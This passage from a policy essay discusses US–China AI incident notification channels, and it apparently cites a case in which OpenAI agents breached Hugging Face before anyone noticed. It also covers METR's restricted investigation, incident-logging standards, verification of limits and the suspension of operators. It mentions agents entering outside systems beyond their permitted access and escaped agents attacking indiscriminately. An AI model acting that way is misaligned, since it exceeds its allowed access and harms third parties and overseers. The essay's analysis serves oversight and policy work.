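The United States and China have begun to address that danger. In September 2026 they were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Within a week they had agreed to set up a communication channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two countries still use different terms in their announcements, with the American one referring to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese one to AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

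In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the time. Outsiders cannot easily check such a promise, and keeping it would not slow a race in which humans make all the decisions.

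Governments can share only what they know through a communication channel. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If the two companies had been in rival countries, OpenAI's government could have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility during those four days. The channel would therefore work better if both countries required developers to monitor their agents and report serious incidents by a deadline. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

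A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would want evidence. METR's investigation suggests that this evidence would be hard to get. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but it limited the questions they could study, removed some details to protect its intellectual property, and did not let them run the main model themselves. A rival government would probably want more access than METR had, and a company would be reluctant to give it even that much.

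Both governments might accept a narrower standard that required records of which operator ran an agent, which outside systems the agent entered and when it stopped, without revealing training methods. METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If companies in both countries used the same definitions, each government could more easily tell whether the other was reporting honestly.

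Agreements of this kind are most likely to last when the same event would harm both sides. Neither government benefits from an escaped agent that attacks everyone, or from a war that begins with a misread intrusion. Their position is close to Jervis's stag hunt, in which better information may be enough to make cooperation safe. Limits on the most capable systems are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that secretly broke them could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a pause without verification to fail for this reason. They add that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

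Inspectors might verify some limits by counting chips and observing data centres, since the largest training runs need a lot of equipment. They would learn much less about what agents inside a permitted data centre were doing.

Authorities could also honour one another's suspensions, so that an operator barred in one country could not move its agents to another. Rival countries might do this for agents that steal indiscriminately, since their own people could be the next victims, but they would have less reason to do it for agents that attack only the other side.
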